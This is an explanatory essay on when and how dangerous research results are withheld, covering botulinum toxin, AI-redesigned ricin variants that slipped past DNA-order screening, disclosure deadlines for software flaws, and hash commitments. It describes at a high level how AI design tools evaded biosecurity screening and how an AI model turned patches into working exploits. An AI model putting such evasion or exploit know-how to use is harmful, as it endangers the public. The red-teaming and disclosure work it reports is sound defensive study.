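In October 2013 *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a botulinum toxin produced by bacteria from a baby with botulism, a paralysing illness. The researchers left out the sequence of the toxin's gene because they feared that somebody would use it to make the toxin. Journals normally require authors to deposit such sequences in a public database, but the editors agreed to let the researchers withhold this one until a treatment had been shown to work.

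Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, which contain antibodies that neutralise the toxin. Scientists classify botulinum toxins by which antitoxin neutralises them, and at the time there were seven types, A to G. In tests on mice, neither a mixture of antitoxins for the separate types nor the US Army's seven-type antitoxin neutralised the new toxin. Its discoverers therefore called it type H, the first new type in about 40 years, as *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* recounts.

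The release condition was far better than Truman's in 1945 because a laboratory could test whether it had been met. It also addressed the reason for secrecy, since a toxin is less useful as a weapon once hospitals can treat its victims.

Further testing contradicted the claim that had caused the alarm. Genetic analysis showed that the toxin was a hybrid of types F and A, and another study found that existing antitoxins could neutralise it. By 2016 it had a new name, botulinum neurotoxin FA, which Pellett, Tepp and colleagues used in their study of the purified toxin, *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (2016). A later study, *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, concluded that antitoxin against type A worked and antitoxin against type F did not. An existing medicine therefore met the condition of being "shown to work", but the condition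 should have specified a dose, because the antitoxins were between 20 and more than 500 times less effective against the hybrid than against the standard toxins.

Withholding the sequence also made the mistake harder to correct. Laboratories without the sequence or the bacterium could not compare the gene with known ones or make the toxin to test against their own antitoxins. Meanwhile, the published claim that no antitoxin could stop the toxin could attract people who wanted to misuse it. No one can say how much sooner open publication would have led to the correction. The researchers could have lowered the risk of error by giving samples to two or three independent antitoxin laboratories before announcing a new type.

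### Ten months of confidential repair

A team led by Microsoft brought in the people who could fix the problem it had found before it published. In autumn 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer there, found a gap in the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA.

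A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. A scientist who wants to test a new protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company, whose software compares the order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens and flags anything too similar. Horvitz and Wittmann used freely available AI design tools to rewrite the sequence of ricin, a well-known poison, while keeping its predicted shape. They generated thousands of versions and asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them, but the suppliers' software missed them.

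The team borrowed its response from computer security, where people who find a software flaw often keep it confidential until it is fixed. Early on, the team had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal, a scientist at the research company BBN, said in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that the team considered people close enough to the problem to include if they had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours.

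The first repairs, for ricin, took a week or two. The team then spent months testing whether the repairs worked more widely. They rewrote 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) and used software to predict the shapes of some 70,000 variants, so that they could pick out those most likely to still function. These were the most important for the screening tools to catch. Horvitz says in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) that the group worked confidentially for ten months and did not go public until companies had widely adopted the repairs. In about July 2024 it notified the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body of more than 40 companies and organisations, and told them where to get the new software.

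Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint of December 2024, that the repaired screening tools caught on average 97 per cent of the variants that looked most likely to work. Before the repairs, some of the tools had flagged almost none of them. The team used computer predictions to judge which variants would work and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many were toxic. The tests covered rewritten versions of known proteins, but an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that companies will eventually need to recognise dangerous proteins that resemble nothing known, which is much harder.

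*Science* published the peer-reviewed version, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, on 2 October 2025, about two years after the discovery. Only part of that delay protected the repairs. Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that the team spent one and a half to two years working out what the paper should contain and how to release it. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another author, wants someone to repeat the study every six months because the AI tools the team tested were already two years old.

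### Who may see the withheld data

Officials, biosecurity groups and scientists gave the authors contradictory advice. Some thought biological information of this kind was too dangerous ever to share, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. When the authors submitted a manuscript with some details removed, the peer reviewers asked for them. Their request was reasonable because a reader cannot check a detection rate without knowing which sequences the software detected and which it missed.

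The authors assessed the marginal risk of releasing each item in their data, meaning how much it would add to what someone could already do with the public AI tools. As a result, they published more than they had in the preprint but withheld three sets of material. The first, the rewritten sequences, would save a malicious reader from having to generate them. The second, the same sequences with the screening results, would save more work, and the third, the complete code, would probably save the most.

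Researchers can apply for this material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. They state who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality requirement. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the paper's authors, said that applicants should usually qualify if they have a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable employer or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, so that they can respond.

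This arrangement provides much of what the H5N1 plan lacked. IBBIS agreed to run it, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to do so indefinitely. If IBBIS closes, a trusted successor will take over the data. The task was also easier than in 2012 because the DNA companies, the most important recipients, already had the fixes and could wait for the paper.

The rules allow IBBIS to move material to a less restricted level, or release it, "when risks subside", but Horvitz gives no test for when they have. A better condition would be that ordinary users can produce equivalent sequences with public software, because releasing the material would then save an attacker very little work. Independence is also a concern, because applicants who want to test the 97 per cent figure must request access from an organisation that helped to produce it and receives money from Microsoft. A reviewer with no connection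 to the paper could hear appeals at little extra cost.

Horvitz believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for dangerous information. Cost could prevent some other authors from copying the arrangement, since few university laboratories could endow a permanent gatekeeper for a single paper. IBBIS is talking to other researchers about handling their data in the same way, which would spread the cost.

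### When reviewers disagree

Critics of prepublication review can point out that experts disagree even when they have read the same manuscript. The biosecurity board reversed itself on Fouchier's paper in a little over three months, and was divided when it did. In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on the board, compared the participants to the blind men in the Buddhist parable who each touch one part of an elephant and quarrel over what it is. She found that there was still no consensus on oversight two years after the reversal.

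Some of these disagreements are factual, and more evidence can settle them. Tests settled whether an antitoxin worked against the botulinum toxin, and better surveys could narrow the estimates of H5N1's fatality rate. Evidence will not settle how long a guaranteed delay to a vaccine is worth accepting to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, but reviewers can at least agree on criteria before they know which paper the criteria will affect. A paper hosted by the National Academies argues that no system for withholding information can work without criteria for when a result has "crossed a line".

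The same paper explains why reviewing proposals before experiments start cannot replace reviewing the finished manuscripts. An experiment can produce an unexpected result or take place outside the usual funding system. Reviewers may also have approved dangerous work because they expected its benefits to outweigh the risks. Any of these can lead to a finished result with no plan for its release.

Splitting a paper into parts, as the Microsoft team did, makes disagreement easier to manage. Reviewers who cannot agree on whether to publish a study may still agree that its conclusions are harmless but its code is harmful. But splitting a paper takes a lot of time, and a result that matters in an outbreak might be needed sooner.

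### Grading data before a model learns from it

Some scientists now want to restrict access to biological data according to what an AI model could learn from them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) sets out the case. Michael Imperiale, one of the dozen researchers who wrote it, was on the biosecurity board during the H5N1 dispute. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on such data after a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA.

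The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, a name that echoes laboratory biosafety levels. Restrictions tighten as the data become more likely to give a model a dangerous ability. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that most biological data would stay open and only a narrow band, such as data connecting the genetics of viruses to their behaviour, would need protection.

This changes what reviewers have to look for. A human reader might learn little from a table of thousands of small measurements, but a model may find a pattern that lets it predict the effect of an untested change. A reviewer who asks only whether a person could follow the paper's instructions would approve such a table. Developers can also filter dangerous text out of a general model's training data, but the data levels would apply earlier, when laboratories decide where to deposit their results.

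Controls would work best on new measurements, especially those that are expensive to repeat, because copies of older data are already in circulation. *Build biological data access controls*, from the training group BlueDot, estimates that controls on a narrow category of data could provide a meaningful delay, but adds that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm this. Researchers could test the idea by training two versions of a small model, one with the restricted category and one without, and comparing them on harmless tasks that require similar skills. If both versions performed equally well, there would be little reason to restrict the data.

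Another option is to control access to the finished tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to verify them. NTI plans to define the tiers more exactly and build a platform to demonstrate the idea with partners. As of 2026 these are proposals, and the White House has a different priority. Its Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets to speed up discovery.

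### American policy since May 2025

US rules on dangerous biological research have changed several times since the H5N1 dispute. The government issued its first policy on dual-use research in 2012 and added others in 2014 and 2017. A combined policy from 2024 would have taken effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed an order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

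The office missed that deadline, which fell in early September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) that the delay had no practical reason. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Universities had prepared for the 2024 rules and then spent almost 15 months without a replacement.

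The new policy works mainly by preventing dangerous experiments. It bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Work on a biological agent falls into this category if it could have serious consequences for society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The consequences can include an information hazard, so a project may be banned partly because of what its results would teach other people. Research that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes can receive federal money if an independent body first reviews and recommends it. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one considers the possible consequences of the work.

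A list is easy to apply but misses dangerous work on anything not on it. A definition based on consequences can cover an unfamiliar organism, but two honest scientists may read it differently. Scientists who find that a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, so some researchers will probably avoid permitted work near the boundary.

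The policy offers little help once a scientist has a dangerous result. Authors must describe their precautions, any information-related conditions on their funding and the status of their institution's review only if a journal tells them to identify such work in the cover letter. The U.S. Government also suggests that journals "could consider" a stricter review than normal for such manuscripts, but it offers no equivalent of IBBIS to hold the details that journals remove. Grant conditions that restrict results are also hard to reconcile with President Reagan's NSDD-189, which relies on classification to restrict them.

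Much of the system had yet to be set up when the policy was published. The policy gives agencies until 18 October 2026 to create the independent review body and until 17 November to publish a list of foreign entities of concern. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their own review committees. The text gives conflicting deadlines for the agencies' guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. The May 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remains in force for federally funded projects until the guidance and the review system are in place. The government says it needs further legislation to stop privately funded work.

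Work done entirely on computers is mostly outside the ban. Scientists may use federal money to build models and design new biological agents with them, unless the project involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy does apply if they propose to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. A team could therefore repeat Microsoft's ricin study with a federal grant, and would have to decide for itself how much to publish.

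## Fixed deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Microsoft's team took its plan for the ricin study from computer security, which has the best-developed system of timed publication. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, somebody who finds a flaw in software tells the maintainer first and the public later, once a fix exists or a set number of days has passed. The maintainer is whoever can change the software, which may be a large company or, for much open-source software, a few volunteers. The finder tells everyone involved the deadline at the start.

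### One flaw, from report to repair

Google Project Zero (2026) published the dates for a flaw in a Dolby audio decoder used in most Android phones. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Android phones transcribe audio messages as they arrive, so an attacker could run code on a phone just by sending it an audio message.

| Date | What happened | Days since the report |
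|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Project Zero reports the flaw privately to Dolby | 0 |
| 18 September | The first fixes reach ChromeOS, Google's laptop operating system | 84 |
| 8 October | The team behind Google's Pixel phones receives Dolby's patch | 104 |
| 15 October | Project Zero publishes the details | 111 |
| 12 November | Samsung becomes the first phone maker to ship the fix | 139 |
| 5 January 2026 | Google ships the fix to Pixel phones | 193 |

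Dolby met the 90-day deadline with six days to spare. Project Zero then waited about four weeks for the fix to spread before publishing the details, but no Android phone had the fix by then. Its own engineers had needed an estimated eight person-weeks to turn the flaw into a working exploit, the code that carries out an attack. Pixel owners got their update 82 days after publication, so a skilled attacker starting from the public report would have had time to build an exploit before then.

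The deadline put more pressure on Dolby, which had to write the fix, than on the phone makers, which had to pass it on. In Project Zero's view, Dolby also played down the danger in its notice to the phone makers by suggesting that an attacker would need other flaws. Android's team rated the flaw Moderate, while Samsung rated it Critical and shipped the fix 54 days before Google did.

An attacker needed another flaw, in a driver on the Pixel, to take over the whole phone. Project Zero reported this flaw to Google's Pixel team on 20 June and published the details on 19 September, after the 90-day deadline had expired. The fix did not reach phones until January. Because Project Zero is part of Google, publishing an unfixed flaw in Google's own phone should make the deadline more credible to other companies, but it did not help Pixel owners that autumn.

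Without a deadline, a maintainer can put off fixing a flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) writes that Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. These delays matter more because attackers find or buy many of the same flaws that researchers report.

### Three clocks

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of software flaws from finders to vendors. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes the details 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help. Waiting for a fix is also risky, because frustrated finders then publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC shortens the period if attackers are already using the flaw,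 and lengthens it if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If they release a fix in that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install it. A vendor that promises a fix within two weeks after the deadline can get 14 more days. Project Zero made ten other exceptions in 2,103 cases. The longest, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

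The AI company Anthropic adopted similar periods for flaws that its Claude models find. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) commits it to sharing details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first. Elsewhere, the same document commits it to waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information on software flaws, complains in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that these statements conflict. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the timing more clearly as 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner.

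| Who sets the clock | No fix | Fix within the deadline | Attackers already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | 45 days | Usually sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days after the fix | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days, sometimes 104 | About 45 days after the fix | 7 days, sometimes 14 |

The extra days after a fix give vendors a strong reason to meet the deadline but hardly any reason to release a fix early. If a vendor releases a fix on day 10, Project Zero publishes on day 40 and Anthropic on about day 55. If the vendor waits until day 90, they publish on day 120 and about day 135. A vendor that cared only about postponing bad publicity would therefore hold a finished fix until the deadline.

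The organisations also disagree about who should know before the public does. CERT/CC tells any trusted party that can contribute to a solution, sometimes including operators of critical infrastructure. By default, Project Zero refuses to share reports with third parties because it has seen leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. That policy left the phone makers in the Dolby case dependent on what Dolby told them.

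Since July 2025 Project Zero has tried to reduce that dependence by announcing each report within about a week. The announcement names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, said it was meant to shorten the time between a supplier's fix and its arrival in other companies' products. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the added pressure on vendors but worried about needless panic.

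The trial was still running in November 2026. That month, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), which lists the reports, included several sent to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The trial covers flaws reported since 1 June 2025, so it should have included the Dolby flaw. If it did, the early notice was not enough to get a fix onto Pixel phones before the details came out.

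### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

The best-known statistical evidence is about 20 years old. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of flaw reports. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled.

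The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the team's data, which covered 2001 to 2003, and presented the raw curves as evidence against the popular belief that publicity speeds fixes. Raw curves can mislead because the flaws that finders publish at once may differ from those they report privately. The statistical estimate is more persuasive if it adjusts for such differences, but it measures the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is supposed to work earlier, through the threat of publication.

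Project Zero's records provide more direct evidence about the effect of threatening to publish. From February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day extension, to July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 of the remaining 298, or 80 per cent, during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. The high rate of fixes during the extension is hard to explain unless vendors were working to the deadline. However, Project Zero had no comparison group without deadlines, and it mostly dealt with companies that could afford security engineers. None of these figures shows whether 45 days works better than 90.

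Deadlines would still do more harm than good if publication caused many attacks. Project Zero maintains that publishing the occasional unfixed flaw makes little difference to attackers in the short run. Its reports usually describe one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone able to build the rest of the chain could probably find a replacement for that link. It also says that it sees no substantial difference in how often attackers reuse flaws published before and after a patch, but gives no numbers. The argument was reasonable when building an exploit took weeks of work by scarce experts, but it weakens as exploits become quicker and easier to build.

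### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Since late 2025, Anthropic has used Claude to search open-source software for flaws. Much of this work used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic shared with about 50 partners before any general release. Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the following counts for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
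| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The reported findings are not a subset of the checked ones, because 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside firm's check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, which may include false alarms.

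Maintainers had patched 12.4 per cent of the reported flaws that Anthropic knew about (629 of 5,087). This share understates the work done so far because many reports are recent and patches take time to write. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers release without an advisory (a public notice of the flaw). But a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if few users have installed it.

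Lag is only part of the explanation, and overloaded maintainers are probably much of the rest. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6.1 per cent, according to figures quoted on a mailing list by Openwall (2026), a security project. By November, all those reports were more than 160 days old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of them. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because some patches go uncounted and, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, the company later removed duplicates from its totals. It would still be far below the 97 per cent that Project Zero reports for the flaws it finds.

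In May, Anthropic reported that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can include only flaws that have already been patched. Businesses using another Claude model to repair their own code, who didn't have to persuade volunteers to do the work, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

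Checking the findings takes skilled people too. The outside firms agreed with Claude's severity rating in 88 per cent of cases, but confirmed only 170 of its 302 critical ratings. A maintainer who can fix only one flaw this week needs to know which matters most, so a human check remains useful even when nearly all the findings are real.

Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace then, and he expected other people to find many of the same flaws before then. The backlog has since grown. Between May and November, the number of candidates rose by nearly 15,000 and the number of reports by about 3,500. This comparison is rough because Anthropic removed duplicates from the totals and many candidates will never warrant a report. But a 90-day deadline that starts when a flaw is reported does not limit how long the finding waits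 to be reported.

### What the ledger reveals at each stage

Anthropic's dashboard includes a ledger of 7,349 entries, each for one finding. An entry opens up in steps:

1. Before the maintainer hears of the flaw, the entry shows only a date and a hash commitment, a fingerprint against which anyone can check the details later.
2. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the entry also shows its status, the date of discovery and the available severity ratings.
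3. When the disclosure window closes, the entry names the project and the type of flaw and links to a page with any published advisory. For most findings that page also has a technical analysis.

Anthropic keeps the fingerprint in the ledger even if it withdraws the finding, so a mistake cannot silently disappear.

This is nearly the reverse of Project Zero's early notice, which names the product at once but doesn't give the severity. A phone maker that reads Project Zero's list knows which supplier to call, but not how urgently. A company reading Anthropic's ledger can learn that somebody has reported a critical flaw, but can't tell whether it uses the affected software. Anthropic's choice is safer for the small projects it deals with, because a project's name might be enough to send attackers looking for the flaw with similar AI tools.

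The dates also let outsiders check whether Anthropic keeps its promises. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication and 168 more that would pass that mark within a month. Readers could see only 27 findings, which did not include a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had already discussed publicly. By November the page listed dozens of public records, including the FreeBSD flaw. Readers still can't tell from a hidden entry whether Anthropic gave the software's maintainer an extension or fell behind.

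### From patch to exploit in hours

An attacker can work out a flaw from its patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program, so withholding technical details for 30 or 45 days after the patch may not keep the flaw secret. This used to be slow. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit, and the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch.

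Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, measured how much faster an AI model could turn security patches into working exploits. They gave Anthropic's models 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but told them nothing about the flaws beyond the component and a severity rating. A run counted as a success only if the exploit read a secret file on the old version and failed on the repaired one. One model, Mythos Preview, produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts fixes in its public code before it ships them to users. The median wait for these patches was 19 days, so an attacker with the same tools could have had a working exploit before users could install the fix.

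The team also tried 21 patches for the core of Windows, where the model had to work from compiled programs. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. The team notes that Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of a company's devices, and that the forced restart comes on day 11.

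Anthropic ran these tests on its own models with the safeguards off, and tested only one step of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone and would not have escaped the full browser's other defences. The Windows exploits work only if the attacker already has access to the machine. Even so, the results from Xiao and colleagues weaken the case for the 45-day wait in their own company's policy. If a model can rebuild the flaw from the patch, withholding the explanation mainly hinders defenders who want to test their systems. The wait may still protect users in other cases, and the model failed to build an exploit for 10 of the 18 Firefox patches and 13 of the 21 Windows patches.

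### Shorter deadlines or slower reports

The security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that AI has made the 90-day window obsolete. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he rejects four assumptions behind it, the first being that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who has spotted it. When Anand reported a payment flaw in spring 2026, the company told him that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. He wants vendors to treat every critical flaw as an emergency and researchers to press for the shortest window they can get.

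One of his examples is a pair of Linux flaws that Hyunwoo Kim found. On 7 May 2026 Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux. Within hours an unrelated person published details of one of the flaws. Kim then released everything, before any distributor had a patch ready. Five days was too long in that case, but a shorter embargo would not have produced a patch.

American officials have considered giving federal agencies three days instead of two weeks to install some patches. This deadline applies to software users and would not change when people who find flaws publish them. A critic quoted by Information Security Buzz thought three days was too short for organisations that patch by hand, but still long enough for attackers with automated tools to exploit the flaws.

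AI therefore gives finders a reason to shorten deadlines, because others may already have found the same flaw, while overworked maintainers need more time. No single deadline suits both, so it is better to set deadlines by severity. Anthropic's policy partly does this already. It sets a seven-day deadline for critical flaws under attack and otherwise asks maintainers how many reports they can handle. A finder who also supplies a tested patch helps the maintainer more than an extra month would.

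### When a deadline can work

A deadline can speed up a fix only if it puts pressure on the people who must write and distribute it. Dolby could write a patch, but only Samsung and Google could put it on their phones, and the deadline applied only to Dolby. Some open-source projects have no active maintainer. If nobody answers within 30 days, Anthropic aims to pass the report to an outside coordinator and publish when the deadline expires, which at least warns users to switch to other software.

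A fixed deadline also helps only if the maintainer can fix the flaw in that time. Microsoft's ricin team could wait for a fix, but nobody could have produced one for H5N1 in 90 days, so a deadline would have set the publication date for the H5N1 papers without making anyone safer by then.

A fix protects users only once they install it, yet all three deadlines run from the report or the patch. When software updates itself, the maker can often count how many copies have the new version. A finder could agree to publish once 90 per cent have it, or on a fixed date if the maker stalls. Medical devices and industrial controllers are harder, because the fix may have to wait months for a maintenance window and the makers may not know which machines have it. The finder then has to guess at a date, and some machines will still be open to attack on that date.

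## Proving that a result exists without publishing it

A researcher who holds back a result may later need to prove when they had it, and other people may want evidence in the meantime that it exists. The researcher can prove the date with a sealed paper or its modern equivalent, a hash commitment, such as the fingerprints in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws. Zero-knowledge proofs can provide some of the evidence that other people want. Google used one in March 2026 when it announced a way to break a common kind of cryptography with fewer resources.

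### Sealed papers

Anyone may leave a sealed paper with the French Academy of Sciences, which has had a formal procedure for this since 1735. Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, who have both chaired its commission on sealed deposits, describe the practice in Pour la Science (2013). In an early example from 1701, the mathematician Johann Bernoulli sent the Academy his solutions to a set of problems and asked it not to open the packet until his brother Jakob had published his. The Academy had received more than 18,000 deposits by 2012, and depositors have asked to open or take back only a small fraction of them.

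The Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004) sets out the current rules for sealed envelopes. The Academy writes the date and a serial number on the envelope, in a register and on the author's receipt. The author can ask for the envelope back unopened, or have a commission open it after two years. After 100 years the Academy may open it anyway. Under the rules, a deposit establishes the date of the discoveries it is "supposed" to contain. The Academy can vouch for the date, and an unbroken seal shows that nobody has changed the text, but no one has checked whether the text is correct.

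In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays, a radiation that almost everything seemed to emit. Over two years he published 14 notes on them in the Academy's journal, and for four of these he had first deposited a sealed paper with a very similar title. English and German laboratories could not find the rays. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited, he secretly removed a prism that the detector needed, and Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing them. N-rays did not exist, and the sealed papers could only have proved when Blondlot claimed to have found them.

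A depositor could also seal several conflicting predictions and later open only the correct one. The Academy accepts at most two deposits a year from each author, which limits this trick, though the rule may have another purpose.

Some scientists sealed papers because the contents were useful in war. Frédéric Joliot refused to withhold his fission papers in the spring of 1939 but stopped publishing when war broke out that September. His team left a sealed letter with the Academy, as Radvanyi (2009) recounts in *Frédéric Joliot-Curie and the first French atomic reactor*.

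Joliot's collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski escaped to England in June 1940. That November, Patrick Blackett sent four of their short papers to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and asked it to keep them until "conditions allow" publication. According to the Royal Society's catalogue, Halban and Kowarski wanted to establish that they and Joliot had been first, and hoped the papers would be printed with their original dates. James Chadwick and David Pye deposited others, bringing the total to twelve. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) describes how Chadwick pressed his thumb into the red wax on some of the envelopes.

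The papers explained what a nuclear reactor needs and how to make plutonium from uranium. They stayed sealed until 31 May 2007, when the physicist Brian Cox opened them to mark an anniversary of Chadwick's discovery of the neutron (Mills, 2018, *Nuclear secrets*). By then, most of the information had been public for decades. The papers were to be withheld "until conditions allow", but, as with Truman's promise of 1945, nobody was given the job of deciding when that time had come.

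### Fingerprints for files

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and almost any change to the file produces a completely different code. One widely used function, SHA-256, gives 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The code for "abc" begins ba7816bf. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 code.

Suppose that a laboratory has measured 2.5 neutrons per fission and wants to be able to prove this later without publishing it now. It can commit itself in three steps:

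1. It writes "Neutrons per fission: 2.5" and adds 32 random characters, again using digits and the letters a to f.
2. It computes the hash of the sentence and the random characters together, and prints the hash in a dated journal.
3. When it is ready to publish, it releases the sentence and the random characters. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the printed one.

The laboratory can't later pretend that it measured 2.8, because it would need a different text with the same hash.

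The random characters are necessary because the sentence is easy to guess. Without them, a rival could hash the sentence with each value from 0.1 to 9.9 and see which of the 99 codes matched the printed one. Even with 10,000 possible wordings for each value, a computer would need to try fewer than a million sentences. The random characters give each sentence about 3.4 × 10³⁸ versions. At a trillion attempts a second, trying them all for a single sentence would take roughly ten billion billion years.

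A laboratory that publishes a hash does not have to trust an archive with its secret, but it has to keep the text safe itself. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, who was serving at the front in the French army, sent the Academy a sealed paper on the random motion of particles. He died a few months later. When the Academy opened the envelope in 2000, with his brother's permission, mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer. If Doeblin had published only a hash and kept the pages with him, the work might have been lost.

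A hash also doesn't prove that a result is correct, any more than a wax seal does. A laboratory can hash a mistaken measurement, or publish several hashes and later reveal only the document that suits it.

### Google's cheaper attack

Google's result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which helps protect web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. An elliptic curve has a rule for adding two of its points to get a third. A bitcoin owner has a secret number, and the owner's public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly work out the secret number from the public key. A large enough quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built such a computer yet.

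How soon that becomes possible depends partly on how big the machine must be. Researchers count the qubits, the quantum equivalent of a computer's bits, and the Toffoli gates, operations that largely determine how long the calculation takes. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported two new circuits, or lists of operations, for the attack. One needs at most 1,200 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

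Those are error-corrected qubits, and each requires hundreds of physical ones. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates, could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it went through.

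Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, had found the underlying improvement about a year earlier. He writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he planned to publish it, as he had with similar work, until people objected that publishing might be unwise. The compromise was to publish the circuits' resource requirements with a proof that the circuits existed.

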